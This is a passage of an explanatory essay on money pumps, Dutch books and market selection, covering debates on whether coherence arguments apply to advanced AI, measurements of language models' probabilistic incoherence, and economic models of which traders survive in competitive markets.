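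A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose a woman has the egg and a dollar. She has no preference between the two together and the album, so she may swap them for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she may then swap the album for the egg, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But her preferences only allow these swaps, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences wanted every trade.

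Thornley's solution is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. The woman has turned down the egg with a dollar, so she will not accept the egg without the dollar. She keeps the album, which she considers no worse than what she started with.

He also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it has given up A and now has to choose between B and C. If both were worse than A, it would have foreseen this and kept A. If only B is worse than A, the policy requires it to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B, but then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, contrary to our assumption.

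If Thornley is right, his objection also undermines Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms, because they assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Bales suspects, without developing the reply, that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an agent's behaviour. He distinguishes this aim from Thornley's question of whether an advanced AI would really decide by maximising expected utility.

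Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, offer a more detailed one. Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences, but he came to think that an agent can do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to filling the gaps in its preferences. Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David likes anchovy most and John likes it least, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

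Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract. John will sometimes let anchovy replace mushroom, and David will sometimes let pepperoni replace anchovy, with the probabilities set so that both replacements happen equally often. If each happens on ten evenings in a hundred, they eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni on ten more evenings and mushroom on ten fewer. Both gain on average, and their joint preferences no longer have a gap.

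Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in this argument. It assumes that John and David have similar beliefs about which offers will come, and that they think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. The second assumption is less strange if something other than the traders does the planning, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or evolution might.

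Thornley answered that the pair miss out on pepperoni because of their veto rule, not the gap. An agent that could foresee pepperoni coming after anchovy would accept the anchovy, while one that couldn't would have no reason to change its preferences because it wouldn't know what it had missed. Wentworth objected that real agents often think ahead without knowing which offers they will get. Thornley replied that such an agent could treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery and apply a similar rule.

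Thornley's reply is strongest against the first of Grace's three routes to consistency, in which agents reform themselves. Selection can act on an animal even if it never notices what it has missed. Thornley accepts that if some sequences of offers are more likely than others, a far-sighted designer could sometimes improve a short-sighted agent by filling its gaps. Selection could presumably do the same to a short-sighted animal. It would have much less to act on in an animal with enough memory and foresight to follow Thornley's policy.

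### Loss by whose standard?

Each of these pumps measures loss by what the agent wants, which an observer has to infer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this leaves a large loophole. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else.

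The agent that paid three units to get from A back to A could be coherent in the same way, if it enjoyed the trip. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to spend time in Paris, so paying two fares to end up back home doesn't mean the airline exploited them.

Shah, writing about advanced AI, concluded that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between the two.

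Grace replies that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that makes it look coherent. Suppose the twitching creature actually has preferences that conflict with spending its life twitching. Like the program with the gym membership, it then has a reason to reform itself, and if it can, its behaviour will change. Grace adds that pressure towards coherence matters even if it makes no behaviour impossible, as long as it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

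Grace thinks that agents under this pressure will usually end up with values close to their original ones, but with less conflict between them. A creature that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue ones or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin. But a creature that values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not inconsistent, so it faces no such internal pressure.

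This is a good answer to Shah if agents have preferences that exist apart from their behaviour. But selection depends on survival and reproduction, not on how well an agent does by its own standard. A creature that truly prefers twitching to eating is perfectly coherent, but it starves. An agent with cyclic preferences about seashells may lose all its shells to a trader and still leave as many descendants as it otherwise would have. A money pump therefore supports premise 2 only when it takes something that affects survival, reproduction or the power to buy more.

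### When exploiters compete

Where people do trade, the agent may still keep its money, because traders compete with each other. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who would pay $10 million for an apple because they believe eating it will save their life. In a competitive market this mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. If they believed that only one farmer's apples would save them, and the farmer knew it, they could lose everything.

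He then works through a money pump for a consumer whose preferences change from day to day. She has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. On any day she counts the food eaten on later days half as much as that day's food. Today she values a plan that gives her *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ units on the three days at

ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃),

where the logarithms mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Tomorrow she will value the remaining food at ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃. Today she would therefore like equal amounts on the last two days, but tomorrow she will want twice as much on the second day as on the third. She is *naive*, which here means that she doesn't expect to change her mind.

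A monopolist offers her 2.91 units today and 1.46 on each of the other two days in exchange for her original plan. The offer is just as good by today's standard, so she accepts. The next day he offers her 1.84 units that day and 0.92 on the last day in exchange for the two portions of 1.46, which is just as good by her new standard.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
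| Before any trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After trading with a monopolist | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| After trading in a competitive market | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The monopolist has taken about a third of a unit, leaving her with less food on every day. If several traders compete for her business, each can win it by offering slightly better terms, until none of them makes a profit. She then trades her plan for 3, 1.5 and 1.5 on the first day, changes her mind on the second, and trades back to 3, 2 and 1, having lost nothing.

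Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove this in general. In a competitive equilibrium, where every market clears and all consumers do what they think is best for them, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, but it requires their preferences to be *time-separable*, meaning roughly that the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for each period.

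Economists have argued either that people with inconsistent preferences would go bankrupt and cease to matter, or that such preferences must be rare because we seldom see anyone money-pumped. The theorem weakens both arguments, because it implies that in a competitive market we would see no money pumps even if inconsistent preferences were everywhere.

Laibson shows that even without competition, the monopolist cannot pump a *sophisticated* consumer, who has the same changing preferences but predicts them correctly. Yariv and Laibson's 2004 version of *Safety in Markets* adds that when trading has costs, pumps are plausible only for people with mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. So changing preferences lose people money here only when combined with false beliefs about themselves.

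The theorem does not cover every agent. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) notes that consumers with changing tastes are in general open to money pumps, and gives a different condition that protects some people whose preferences are not time-separable. The theorem is also about preferences that change over time, so it does not directly cover an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A all at once. Competition between traders would probably still help that agent. If a second trader offered the swaps for half a unit, the agent would switch to him, and further competition would push the charge down towards the cost of making a swap.

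A consumer who escapes the pump can still do badly. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for the three days, trades freely in a competitive market, and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, but the new plan is worse by her standards on each of the three days. Selection still might not act against her, since she has lost no food overall.

Competition also protects people less when they overlook part of a price. Laibson reports an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who ran 80 auctions on eBay. The average auction brought in $7.54 with free postage and $10.14 with a $3.99 postage charge, including that charge. Buyers therefore paid $2.60 more because part of the price was labelled as postage.

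Laibson explains why an honest competitor may not put a stop to such things. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to provide. Half the customers fail to foresee $40 in extra fees, which the others avoid with $5 worth of trouble. Competition drives the basic price down to $80, at which the bank breaks even. The careless customers pay $120, while the careful ones bear a cost of $85, including their trouble. A rival that charges $100 with no extra fees and warns everyone about the first bank's fees will win no business, because a customer who heeds the warning does better by staying with the first bank and avoiding them. The careless can therefore go on paying extra indefinitely. They lose money because they fail to foresee the fees, not because their preferences are inconsistent, so they are not victims of a money pump.

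### Dutch books and language models

The *Dutch book* is the counterpart of the money pump for probabilities. It is a set of bets, at odds an agent has stated, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose a man says that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.6 and that the probability of no rain is also 0.6. He should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar whether or not it rains.

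The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent if and only if the agent's probabilities are incoherent. As with preferences, coherence is a weak requirement. The forager with a reversed inductive rule would starve where fruit ripened regularly, but nobody could make a Dutch book against it, because its probabilities are coherent.

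In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar used de Finetti's theorem to measure the incoherence of 15 AI language models. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date in late 2025, they gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They used four basic ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 times the usual daily variation. These combine into 14 questions, such as whether the return would fall in either of the two middle ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, so a model could not see its other answers.

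Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit of total stake. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. The bettor can buy a third of a unit on each part, for 0.2611 in all, and sell a third of a unit on the whole range, for 0.2722. The payouts on these bets cancel out whatever the shares do, so the bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011, or 1.1 per cent of the total stake.

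The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 per cent of the stake for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95 per cent of its answers were the same in all five rounds of questions. Its incoherence grew when the questions linked two companies or several days, and when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning. It almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions in one session, which suggests that the model could make its answers consistent when it had them together. People can be inconsistent in a similar way when they don't consider their beliefs together, as David Lewis was about his street and his railway.

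The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If this holds more widely, selection for accurate forecasts could increase coherence even if nobody made a Dutch book.

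However, the models' incoherence varied roughly a hundredfold, while their accuracy scores varied by only about 10 per cent, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which could have made those models look both more accurate and more coherent. Coherence does not by itself produce accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who was certain that every share price would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly coherent.

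Language models seem to do better on preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The choices were transitive in nearly every case, so a simple money pump would rarely have worked. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured it. Buchanan and Foster warn that if a model's choices did form a cycle, a trader could exploit it to take money from the person the model was acting for. Because that person would bear the loss, it would affect which models survived only if users noticed and switched to another model.

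Nobody has collected the profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated, because nobody can bet against the models at the odds they produce. The 20 per cent figure measures how inconsistent a model's answers are. Someone would lose money from that inconsistency if they used the model to set prices in a betting market and let strangers trade at those prices. Until then, it does harm only when a user acts on a wrong probability, and a user with coherent but equally inaccurate forecasts would face the same danger.

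## Which traders markets drive out

A Dutch book requires somebody to notice and exploit an agent's inconsistency. Traders in an ordinary market can profit from others' mistakes without looking for them. They buy what they think is cheap, and those who judge badly may lose money to those who judge well. The *market selection hypothesis* is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs until the others have negligible influence on the market. It has led to an unusually exact theory of competitive elimination, which can be used to calculate how fast traders lose wealth.

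### Alchian and Friedman

The argument began with firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that economists can predict which firms will last without knowing how their managers think, because firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the results. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while the only people still travelling are those who picked it by luck, though we might call them wise.

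Even very long success can be luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, we need to know how many firms started out before we can conclude that a firm has lasted a century because its managers reason well.

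Alchian also insisted that a firm needs only to make a profit, not the largest possible profit. It has to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be bad at business. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. He added that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the logical and careful.

According to Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953 that natural selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximise their profits. He argued that a business that happens to act like a rational, well-informed maximiser will prosper and expand, even if its owner decides by habit or at random. Other businesses will lose resources and can last only with money from outside. People often credit Friedman with the whole argument,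 but Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, say this is wrong. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the argument to share prices. He argued that if some investors forecast consistently better than others, they will grow richer, their forecasts will influence prices more, and prices will move closer to the true values.

Unlike Alchian's version, Friedman's assumes that some of the competitors are maximisers. It also assumes that maximising profits is a good way to survive, which is not always true when profits are uncertain. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost surely fail eventually. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, and a run of losses will eventually use up that reserve. A firm that keeps more of its earnings may have a chance of lasting for ever.

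### How fast a wrong belief loses money

The theory is more precise for investors. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) models a market in which one of several outcomes occurs in each round, with probabilities that never change. Before each round, traders divide all their wealth among tickets for the different outcomes. A ticket pays one unit if its outcome occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Prices adjust to demand, so the traders who backed the actual outcome share the whole pot in proportion to what they staked on it.

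Suppose it rains with probability 0.6 in every round. Anna believes this, while Ben thinks the probability is 0.5. Each starts with $100 and stakes it in proportion to their beliefs, so Anna puts $60 on rain and $40 on no rain, and Ben puts $50 on each. If it rains, Anna gets 60/110 of the $200, or $109.09, and Ben gets $90.91. If it stays dry, Anna gets 40/90 of the $200, or $88.89, and Ben gets $111.11.

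The ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's is therefore multiplied by 60/50 = 1.2 when it rains and by 40/50 = 0.8 when it doesn't. Ticket prices cancel out of the ratio because they affect both traders equally, even if other people join the market. In ten typical rounds it rains six times, which multiplies the ratio by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22.

Because wealth multiplies from round to round, it is easiest to work with logarithms. The *long-run growth rate* is the average logarithm of the factor by which wealth multiplies each period. For the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's, it is

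0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201.

Ben's wealth therefore falls by about 2.0 per cent relative to Anna's in an average round, and halves relative to hers in about 34 rounds.

The same calculation works for any number of outcomes. If outcome *s* has true probability *q*ₛ and a trader stakes a share *b*ₛ of their wealth on it, the trader falls behind someone who stakes the true probabilities at the rate

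*D* = Σ *q*ₛ ln(*q*ₛ/*b*ₛ),

where Σ means that we add up the terms for all the outcomes. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the stakes match the true probabilities and positive otherwise. If two traders are both wrong, the one with the larger divergence falls behind the other at a rate equal to the difference.

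Traders whose beliefs are only slightly wrong lose money very slowly. Clara believes that the probability of rain is 0.59. Her divergence is about 0.0002, so her wealth relative to Anna's takes about 3,300 rounds to halve. That is about 13 years at one round every trading day, or about 280 years at one round a month.

These rates are averages, and luck can hide them for a long time. After 34 rounds, Ben still has about a one in four chance of being ahead of Anna. Economists say that a trader *vanishes* when the trader's share of total wealth goes to zero, so in a growing market Ben's own wealth could still increase as he vanishes in this sense.

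The divergence also differs from ordinary distance. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening, someone who believes 3 per cent loses about 0.9 per cent of relative wealth per round, while someone who believes 0.1 per cent loses about 1.4 per cent, even though 0.1 is closer to 1. The worst mistake is to stake nothing on an outcome that can occur, because a trader who always does so loses everything the first time it occurs.

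### An incoherent trader

Ben is wrong about the weather, but his probabilities are coherent because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. Dan violates this logical constraint by giving rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. He cannot bet 110 per cent of his wealth, so he divides both numbers by 1.1 and bets 54.5 per cent on rain and 45.5 per cent on no rain.

| | Stated probabilities (rain, no rain) | Share staked on rain | Loss per round relative to Anna | Rounds until relative wealth halves |
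| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben | 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 2.0% | 34 |
| Dan | 0.6, 0.5 | 54.5% | 0.6% | 115 |
| Clara | 0.59, 0.41 | 59% | 0.02% | 3,300 |

Dan contradicts himself and still outlasts Ben, gaining on him by about 1.4 per cent a round. Nobody could tell from Dan's bets that he is inconsistent, because anyone who divides all their wealth between two outcomes stakes shares that add up to 1. He bets exactly as a coherent trader would who believed that the probability of rain was 0.545. A trader who gave rain a probability of 0.66 and no rain 0.44 would be just as incoherent as Dan, but would stake 60 per cent on rain and 40 per cent on no rain, and so would lose nothing to Anna.

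Premise 1, that violating a logical constraint changes behaviour, therefore fails in this market, because having a limited amount of money makes everyone bet as if they were coherent. The market selects for accuracy. It works against incoherence only where incoherent beliefs, once scaled to fit a budget, are further from the truth. (Dan could of course fall victim to a Dutch book if he accepted bets at the odds he states.)

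A trader can be accurate and coherent and still disappear from the market sooner than Ben. Eric agrees with Anna about the rain and wants as much money as possible on average, a preference that satisfies the axioms of expected utility. Suppose he is a small trader and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains sells for 55 cents. If he stakes everything on rain, his average return is 9 per cent a round, compared with 1 per cent if he bets in Anna's proportions. But he loses everything on the first dry day, and his chance of getting through ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Anna follows the *Kelly rule*, which maximises the long-run growth rate of her money instead of the average amount. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that a rational trader who does not maximise this growth rate can lose out to traders whose rules are not rational.

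### Traders who learn

Ben, Clara and Dan have a second fault, which is that they never learn from the weather. A *Bayesian* learns by starting with a probability for each of several hypotheses and updating it after each round. To update, the Bayesian multiplies each probability by how probable that hypothesis made the outcome, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Blume and Easley (2008) point out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that the distribution of wealth in the betting market changes in the same way. Suppose a Bayesian thinks that the probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.5, and considers the two equally likely. After a rainy round, the hypothesis of 0.6 has a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.25), or 54.5 per cent, which is also Anna's share of the $200. The price of a rain ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it always equals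 the Bayesian's forecast. The price can therefore become a better forecast even if no trader changes their mind.

But prices cannot end up more accurate than the best trader's beliefs. If nobody is right, the trader with the smallest divergence ends up with nearly all the wealth, and prices settle at that trader's mistaken beliefs. If two traders have the same divergence, neither keeps nearly all the wealth permanently. For example, if Ben's only rival thought the probability of rain was about 0.695, each would at times own almost everything, and prices would swing between their beliefs forever.

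A mind that ignores experience but starts out nearly right can do better for a very long time than one that learns. Laura uses Laplace's rule of succession, so she starts with no opinion about the rain and moves steadily towards the truth, but she loses money to Anna while she is learning. On a typical run, her relative wealth falls to about 20 per cent of its starting value after 100 rounds and about 2 per cent after 10,000. Clara, who never learns, still has about 13 per cent after 10,000 rounds, and Laura overtakes her only after roughly 20,000.

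Easley and colleagues measure a trader's *regret*, or how far the logarithm of the trader's wealth falls below what it would have been under the best fixed division of stakes, chosen in hindsight. They prove that a trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. Laura's regret per round goes to zero, which computer scientists usually count as success. But her total regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while Anna's stays constant on average, so Laura vanishes.

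A Bayesian who considered only a short list of hypotheses that included the true one would also drive Laura out. But the list might leave out the true hypothesis. A Bayesian who considers only 0.5 and 0.7 will become almost certain of 0.5, which has a slightly smaller divergence from the truth, and will then lose money as fast as Ben. Laura would eventually drive out this Bayesian, since she keeps getting closer to the truth.

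Easley and colleagues also consider Bayesians who have the true hypothesis on their list but make tiny random errors in weighting new evidence. The errors average out to zero, yet these traders never settle on the truth and lose out to any rival who does. The trader with the incomplete list also vanishes, despite updating perfectly. Both kinds of trader keep making wrong forecasts, so the failure of those who misweigh evidence does not clearly show that markets select directly against bad reasoning.

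Even the reversed inductive rule is coherent, so it is hard to show that a trader is not Bayesian. Blume and Easley point out that someone who saw every forecast a trader ever made could not prove it without knowing something about the trader's initial beliefs. When economists say that markets select for Bayesians, they mean Bayesians whose initial beliefs did not rule out the truth.

### Who survives when traders also spend

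The traders described so far reinvest all their wealth. Real investors also spend some of it, and how much they spend affects their survival in the market as much as what they believe.

A market is *complete* if, for every possible situation, people can buy or put together a claim that pays out only in that situation. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni studied a complete market in which all income comes from assets with uncertain yields, such as orchards. He proved that if some traders have correct beliefs and everyone is equally patient, then everyone who survives makes correct forecasts. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to complete markets in general. They found that survival depends only on a trader's beliefs and *discount factor*, which measures how much the trader values consumption in the next period compared with consumption now.

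When probabilities do not change over time, each trader has a survival index equal to

ln(discount factor) − *D*,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trader's beliefs. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes.

Suppose Anna's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98. In the simplest version of the model, Anna then spends 5 per cent of her wealth each round and Ben spends 2 per cent. Anna's index is ln 0.95, or −0.051, and Ben's is ln 0.98 − 0.020, or −0.040. Ben now gains on Anna by about 1.1 per cent a round, because his lower spending saves him more than his false belief loses him. He ends up with nearly everything, and the price of a rain ticket settles at the wrong value of 0.5. Clara would outlast Anna if she spent just 0.03 per cent less of her wealth each round.

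Attitudes to risk don't matter in this theorem, but it excludes people like Eric. It assumes that everyone values a little consumption enormously when they have almost none, so nobody gambles everything on one outcome. Blume and Easley explain the result by looking at whole histories. Ben is certain that in the long run it will rain half the time, so he is willing to sell whatever he would own in histories where it rains 60 per cent of the time in exchange for more in the histories he believes in. Anna is willing to do the opposite. Since it does rain 60 per cent of the time, she ends up with everything. They make these trades whether they are bold or cautious.

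Among Bayesians who are equally patient and have not ruled out the truth, the market selects for those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. A trader who allows for the possibility that today's rain depends on yesterday's has two numbers to learn instead of one. If the days are independent, that trader eventually learns this, but still loses out to Bayesians who never considered the possibility of dependence.

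The theorem also assumes that the economy does not grow or shrink without limit. If it does, the index has an extra term that depends on how quickly a trader's satisfaction levels off as consumption rises. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about the average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually vanish, but with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market.

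Errors can also partly compensate for one another. In *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev 2012), investors learn about economic growth from a public signal that carries some real information. If some investors trust the signal too much and others too little, ignoring it can do less harm than exaggerating it. The survivor may be an investor who wrongly thinks the signal is pure noise, while one who greatly overestimates it vanishes.

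### When accurate traders cannot bet against the others

The most important condition is that the market is complete. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives a simple example of what can happen in an incomplete market. Two traders start with equal wealth and can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader knows this. The other plainly disregards causal regularity, and is always certain that the asset is about to triple their money, however often it has only doubled it.

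The two traders are equally patient and have the same attitude to risk, but the optimist has more reason to save. Under the preferences Blume and Easley assume, the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from one half in the first period to about 16 per cent in the fifth and 2.5 per cent in the tenth.

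Given what the asset really yields, the accurate trader's plan of saving a quarter is best, and the optimist's plan leads to less enjoyment than the optimist expects. But the accurate trader has no way to profit from the optimist's error. If the two could trade tickets that paid out only when the asset doubled in value, the accurate trader could buy them cheaply from the optimist. Blume and Easley say that in a version of the example with such tickets, where the optimist is not completely certain, the optimist would vanish.

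They admit the example is contrived, with numbers chosen to get this result. But the theorems assume tickets for every possible situation, which no real market offers. Nobody seems to know in general which missing tickets would let which mistaken traders survive.

### Noise traders

Economists call people who trade on worthless information *noise traders*. Bradford De Long and three colleagues argued in 1991 that noise traders could survive as a group and even come to dominate a market. In their model, noise traders underestimate risk, so they take more of it and earn higher returns on average. Most of them do badly, but a few become so rich that the group's share of wealth increases.

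The following example shows both the appeal and the weakness of this argument. Each investor bets on a private coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a correct bet doubles the money staked. Careful investors put 60 per cent of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails, while reckless ones put 90 per cent on heads.

| | Careful investors | Reckless investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth multiplies by, after heads | 1.2 | 1.8 |
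| Wealth multiplies by, after tails | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average growth in money per round | 4% | 16% |
| Typical change in wealth per round | +2% | −25% |

If 1,000 people of each kind start with a dollar, the reckless group will have about three times as much money as the careful group after ten rounds, because a few of its members got heads almost every time. After 100 rounds the reckless group will probably have far less than the careful group. Its expected average still grows by 16 per cent a round, but by then nearly all of that average comes from runs of luck so rare that a group of 1,000 is unlikely to include one.

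Blume and Easley make this objection in general terms. De Long and colleagues' argument works if we first assume infinitely many noise traders and then let time pass. With any fixed number of traders, however large, every noise trader's share goes to zero, and so does the group's. Blume and Easley also object that De Long and colleagues took prices as given. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders could profit from those mistakes.

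Both objections concern the very long run. Over ten rounds the reckless group is ahead, and real markets keep gaining newcomers who have not yet had time to lose their money. The theorems leave out newcomers because every trader in them lives forever.

### Survival is not influence

Friedman's argument was meant to show that irrational traders do not affect prices for long. But Leonid Kogan and colleagues showed in 2006 that such traders can still have a large effect on some prices even after their share of the wealth has become negligible.

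This could happen in the betting market. Suppose an event has a chance of one in 100,000, and that traders who know this own 99.9 per cent of all wealth. One trader, who owns the other 0.1 per cent, is obsessed with the event and stakes a tenth of their money on it. That is ten times as much as everyone else put together stakes on it, so the price is about eleven times what it should be. The trader will probably lose that money, but the price is wrong until then.

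Traders who violate expected utility theory can also survive. Many people prefer to bet on known odds rather than unknown ones, even when this conflicts with the theory. In 2008, Scott Condie studied how such people would do in a complete market. He modeled them as traders who consider a range of probabilities and judge each investment by the worst of them. If the total amount of goods in the economy never varies, these traders can refuse to bet and keep what they have. They then survive alongside traders with perfectly accurate beliefs, but have no effect on prices.

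If the total varies, somebody has to bear the risk, and the market pays them for it. Condie found that cautious traders then vanish if the truth lies strictly within the range they consider and some traders with ordinary preferences have accurate beliefs. The cautious traders either avoid the risk and miss the reward, or accept it and behave as though they held the most pessimistic belief in their range.

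This is a better test of the claim about logic than most, because Condie's traders violate a constraint on preferences, not just one on accuracy. Whether they vanish depends on whether they can avoid betting. Ben's false belief about rain would also have lost him nothing if he had been allowed to keep his money out of the market.

### When knowing the truth is not enough

Even in a complete market, a trader with correct beliefs can vanish if there are enough rivals. In a preliminary draft, *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, Massari (2014) considers a market with infinitely many traders.

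Suppose somebody picks the probability of rain at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then keeps it fixed. Skilled traders know how the probability was chosen and learn from the weather as Laura does. Nobody can do better without knowing the future, so their beliefs are exactly right. Unskilled traders never learn. Each is certain of a different probability, and together they cover every possible value.

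Some unskilled traders will always, by luck, have a belief very close to the frequency of rain so far. As a group, they forecast as well as the skilled traders, because wealth moves between them as probability moves between a Bayesian's hypotheses. The outcome then depends on how much each group saves. Almost every unskilled trader thinks that prices are wrong and sees bargains. If the traders are fairly tolerant of risk, this makes the unskilled ones save more, and the skilled traders vanish. If the traders are more cautious, it makes the unskilled ones save less, and they vanish instead. With logarithmic utility, the borderline case, both groups survive.

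Prices become accurate in every case, because the unskilled traders who remain are the ones whose beliefs happened to fit. Friedman is therefore right about prices here, but wrong about who survives. Nobody can tell in advance which unskilled traders will remain.

No real market has infinitely many traders, but Massari defends the assumption as an approximation to markets with so many similar investors that trading has not yet separated them. This defence is reasonable, since it takes thousands of rounds to separate Clara from Anna, and it gives some support to De Long and colleagues, who needed the same assumption.

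### When each kind of trader helps the other

In the betting market, ticket prices cancel out when we compare two traders, so Ben falls behind Anna at the same rate whether people like him are common or rare. In other markets, an investor's success may depend on how many others think the same way. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) presents a simple model of this with two types of trader. Rational traders follow disciplined rules, while boundedly rational ones rely on emotion, rules of thumb or recent trends.

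Let *x* be the share of rational traders. The fitness of the two types is

rational: *a* + *b*(1 − *x*) − *k*ᵣ

boundedly rational: *c* + *dx* − *k*ₙ

Here *a* and *c* are basic levels of success, and *k*ᵣ and *k*ₙ are the costs of trading in each way, including the cost of gathering information. The term *b*(1 − *x*) is what rational traders earn from other people's mistakes, so it is largest when mistakes are common. The term *dx* is what the others gain from the presence of rational traders, who keep prices close to their true values and are ready to buy and sell.

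Zhang assumes that each type grows in proportion to its fitness, as money flows to successful traders and people imitate them. The share of rational traders then changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*) × (fitness of rational traders − fitness of the others).

The share stops changing when the two types are equally fit, at

*x*\* = (*a* + *b* − *c* − *k*ᵣ + *k*ₙ)/(*b* + *d*).

If *b* + *d* is positive and the numerator of this fraction lies between 0 and *b* + *d*, each type has the advantage when it is rare. Both types therefore survive, and the market moves to *x*\* from any starting mixture.

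In Zhang's example, *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, *d* is 0.6, and rational trading has an extra cost of 0.4. This gives *x*\* = 0.6/1.6, so 37.5 per cent of traders are rational in the long run. If 20 per cent were rational, they would have a fitness of 1.4 against 1.12 for the others, so their share would rise. If 60 per cent were rational, their fitness would be 1.0 against 1.36, so their share would fall.

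Zhang suggests that algorithms and AI make disciplined trading cheaper. If the extra cost of rational trading fell from 0.4 to zero, the share of rational traders would rise to 62.5 per cent. The other traders would disappear only if rational trading became cheaper than the alternative by at least 0.6.

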